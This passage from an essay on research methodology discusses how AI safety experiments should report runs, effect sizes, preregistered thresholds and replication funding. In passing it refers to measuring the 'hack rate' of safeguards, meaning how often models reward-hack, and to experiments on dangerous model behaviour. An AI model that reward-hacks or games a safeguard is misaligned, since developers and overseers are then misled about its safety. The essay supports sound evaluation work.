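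Recht's position leaves some room for safety rules, since Recht strongly agrees with a comment by Gelman, who accepts rules made for safety or public policy but doubts that restricting researchers will speed up progress. The seven items are closer to Recht's proposal than to the statistical rules Recht opposes, because most are requests to share records and none requires a significance test.

Reviewers may also treat a completed checklist as proof of good research. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) distinguishes basic integrity checks, such as whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, from judgements of scientific value. Hullman considers AI reviewers well suited to integrity checks, but warns against using signs such as preregistration or robustness to rank papers. If reviewers reward what is easy to measure, researchers will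 put less effort into what is harder to measure, such as better theory. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming.

This could easily happen with the number of runs. If a conference required ten runs per condition, some teams would move to trivial environments where ten runs take little compute, even if they reveal little about dangerous behaviour. A better use of the ledger is to check whether a paper's runs support its claims. A paper with one run could pass if its only claim is that something can happen.

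### Significance thresholds and early warnings

Agarwal and colleagues want more careful statistics but reject significance thresholds, partly because even a trivial effect can become significant with enough data. They recommend reporting the size of an effect with an interval. For small safety experiments, this would improve on a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", as long as the interval is based on runs.

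Developers still have to decide whether to use a safeguard or release a model, and without any threshold they could interpret an ambiguous result however they like. McCaslin and colleagues offer a useful alternative, which is to state what results would contradict a conclusion and whether the team registered those conditions in advance. A team might write, "We will not call this safeguard reliable if any of its ten runs has a hack rate above 5%." This sets a threshold for the hack rate instead of a p-value.

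Strict rules could also delay warnings about real dangers. A journal that required p < 0.05 from a two-sided permutation test would reject every warning from an experiment with three runs per condition, however alarming the results.

The amount of evidence needed before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If ignoring a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the danger has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being real, or about 5%. One bad run could be enough to raise the chance above 5%, especially if people have read the transcripts and found the behaviour convincing.

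By the same reasoning, a claim that a model is safe or that a safeguard works needs much more evidence, because acting on a false reassurance could do serious harm. Three clean runs may justify further research on a safeguard, but not relying on it. False alarms also do harm. They can lead developers to abandon a useful safeguard, and too many of them would make people less likely to believe the next warning. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to help governments and others avoid both too little caution and too much.

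A team can follow these recommendations and still publish a warning promptly. It can release the result of a single run on the day the run finishes, along with a record of how many other runs the team tried.

### Who would pay for repeat experiments?

Good records make a published result easier to check, but someone still has to check it. In an online discussion, a junior researcher who had struggled to reproduce several well-received safety papers proposed a small team of early-career researchers to check results full time, for about $200,000 a year. The researcher estimated that a junior person could establish how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. At that rate, three people each spending 1,500 hours a year could check 180 to 450 papers annually.

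That estimate is plausible for rerunning an evaluation or reanalysing saved scores. Repeating the training would take longer and add computing costs, which vary widely. Twenty runs at about $60 each, the price of the more expensive runs in *Steering RL Training*, would cost $1,200. Ten runs of the corrected RLHF story task would cost roughly $12,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A team with a modest computing budget could therefore repeat many small-model experiments properly, but not the training of a frontier model.

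The proposal attracted some interest from possible funders. One person said they would probably give at least $100,000 in the first year to an organisation that did this well. Another offered $250 for a good-faith attempt to repeat one paper, and $250 more if the result failed to replicate. The second payment is a bad incentive because it rewards researchers for finding a failure. Funders should pay the same amount whatever the result, and agree in advance that the team will publish it.

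A failed replication doesn't prove that the original paper was wrong. The new team may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out an important detail. Running the original code unchanged before trying any corrections and asking the original researchers to comment on the plan can help separate these explanations. The new team should also keep a ledger, since a replication with two runs can mislead readers as easily as the original experiment could.
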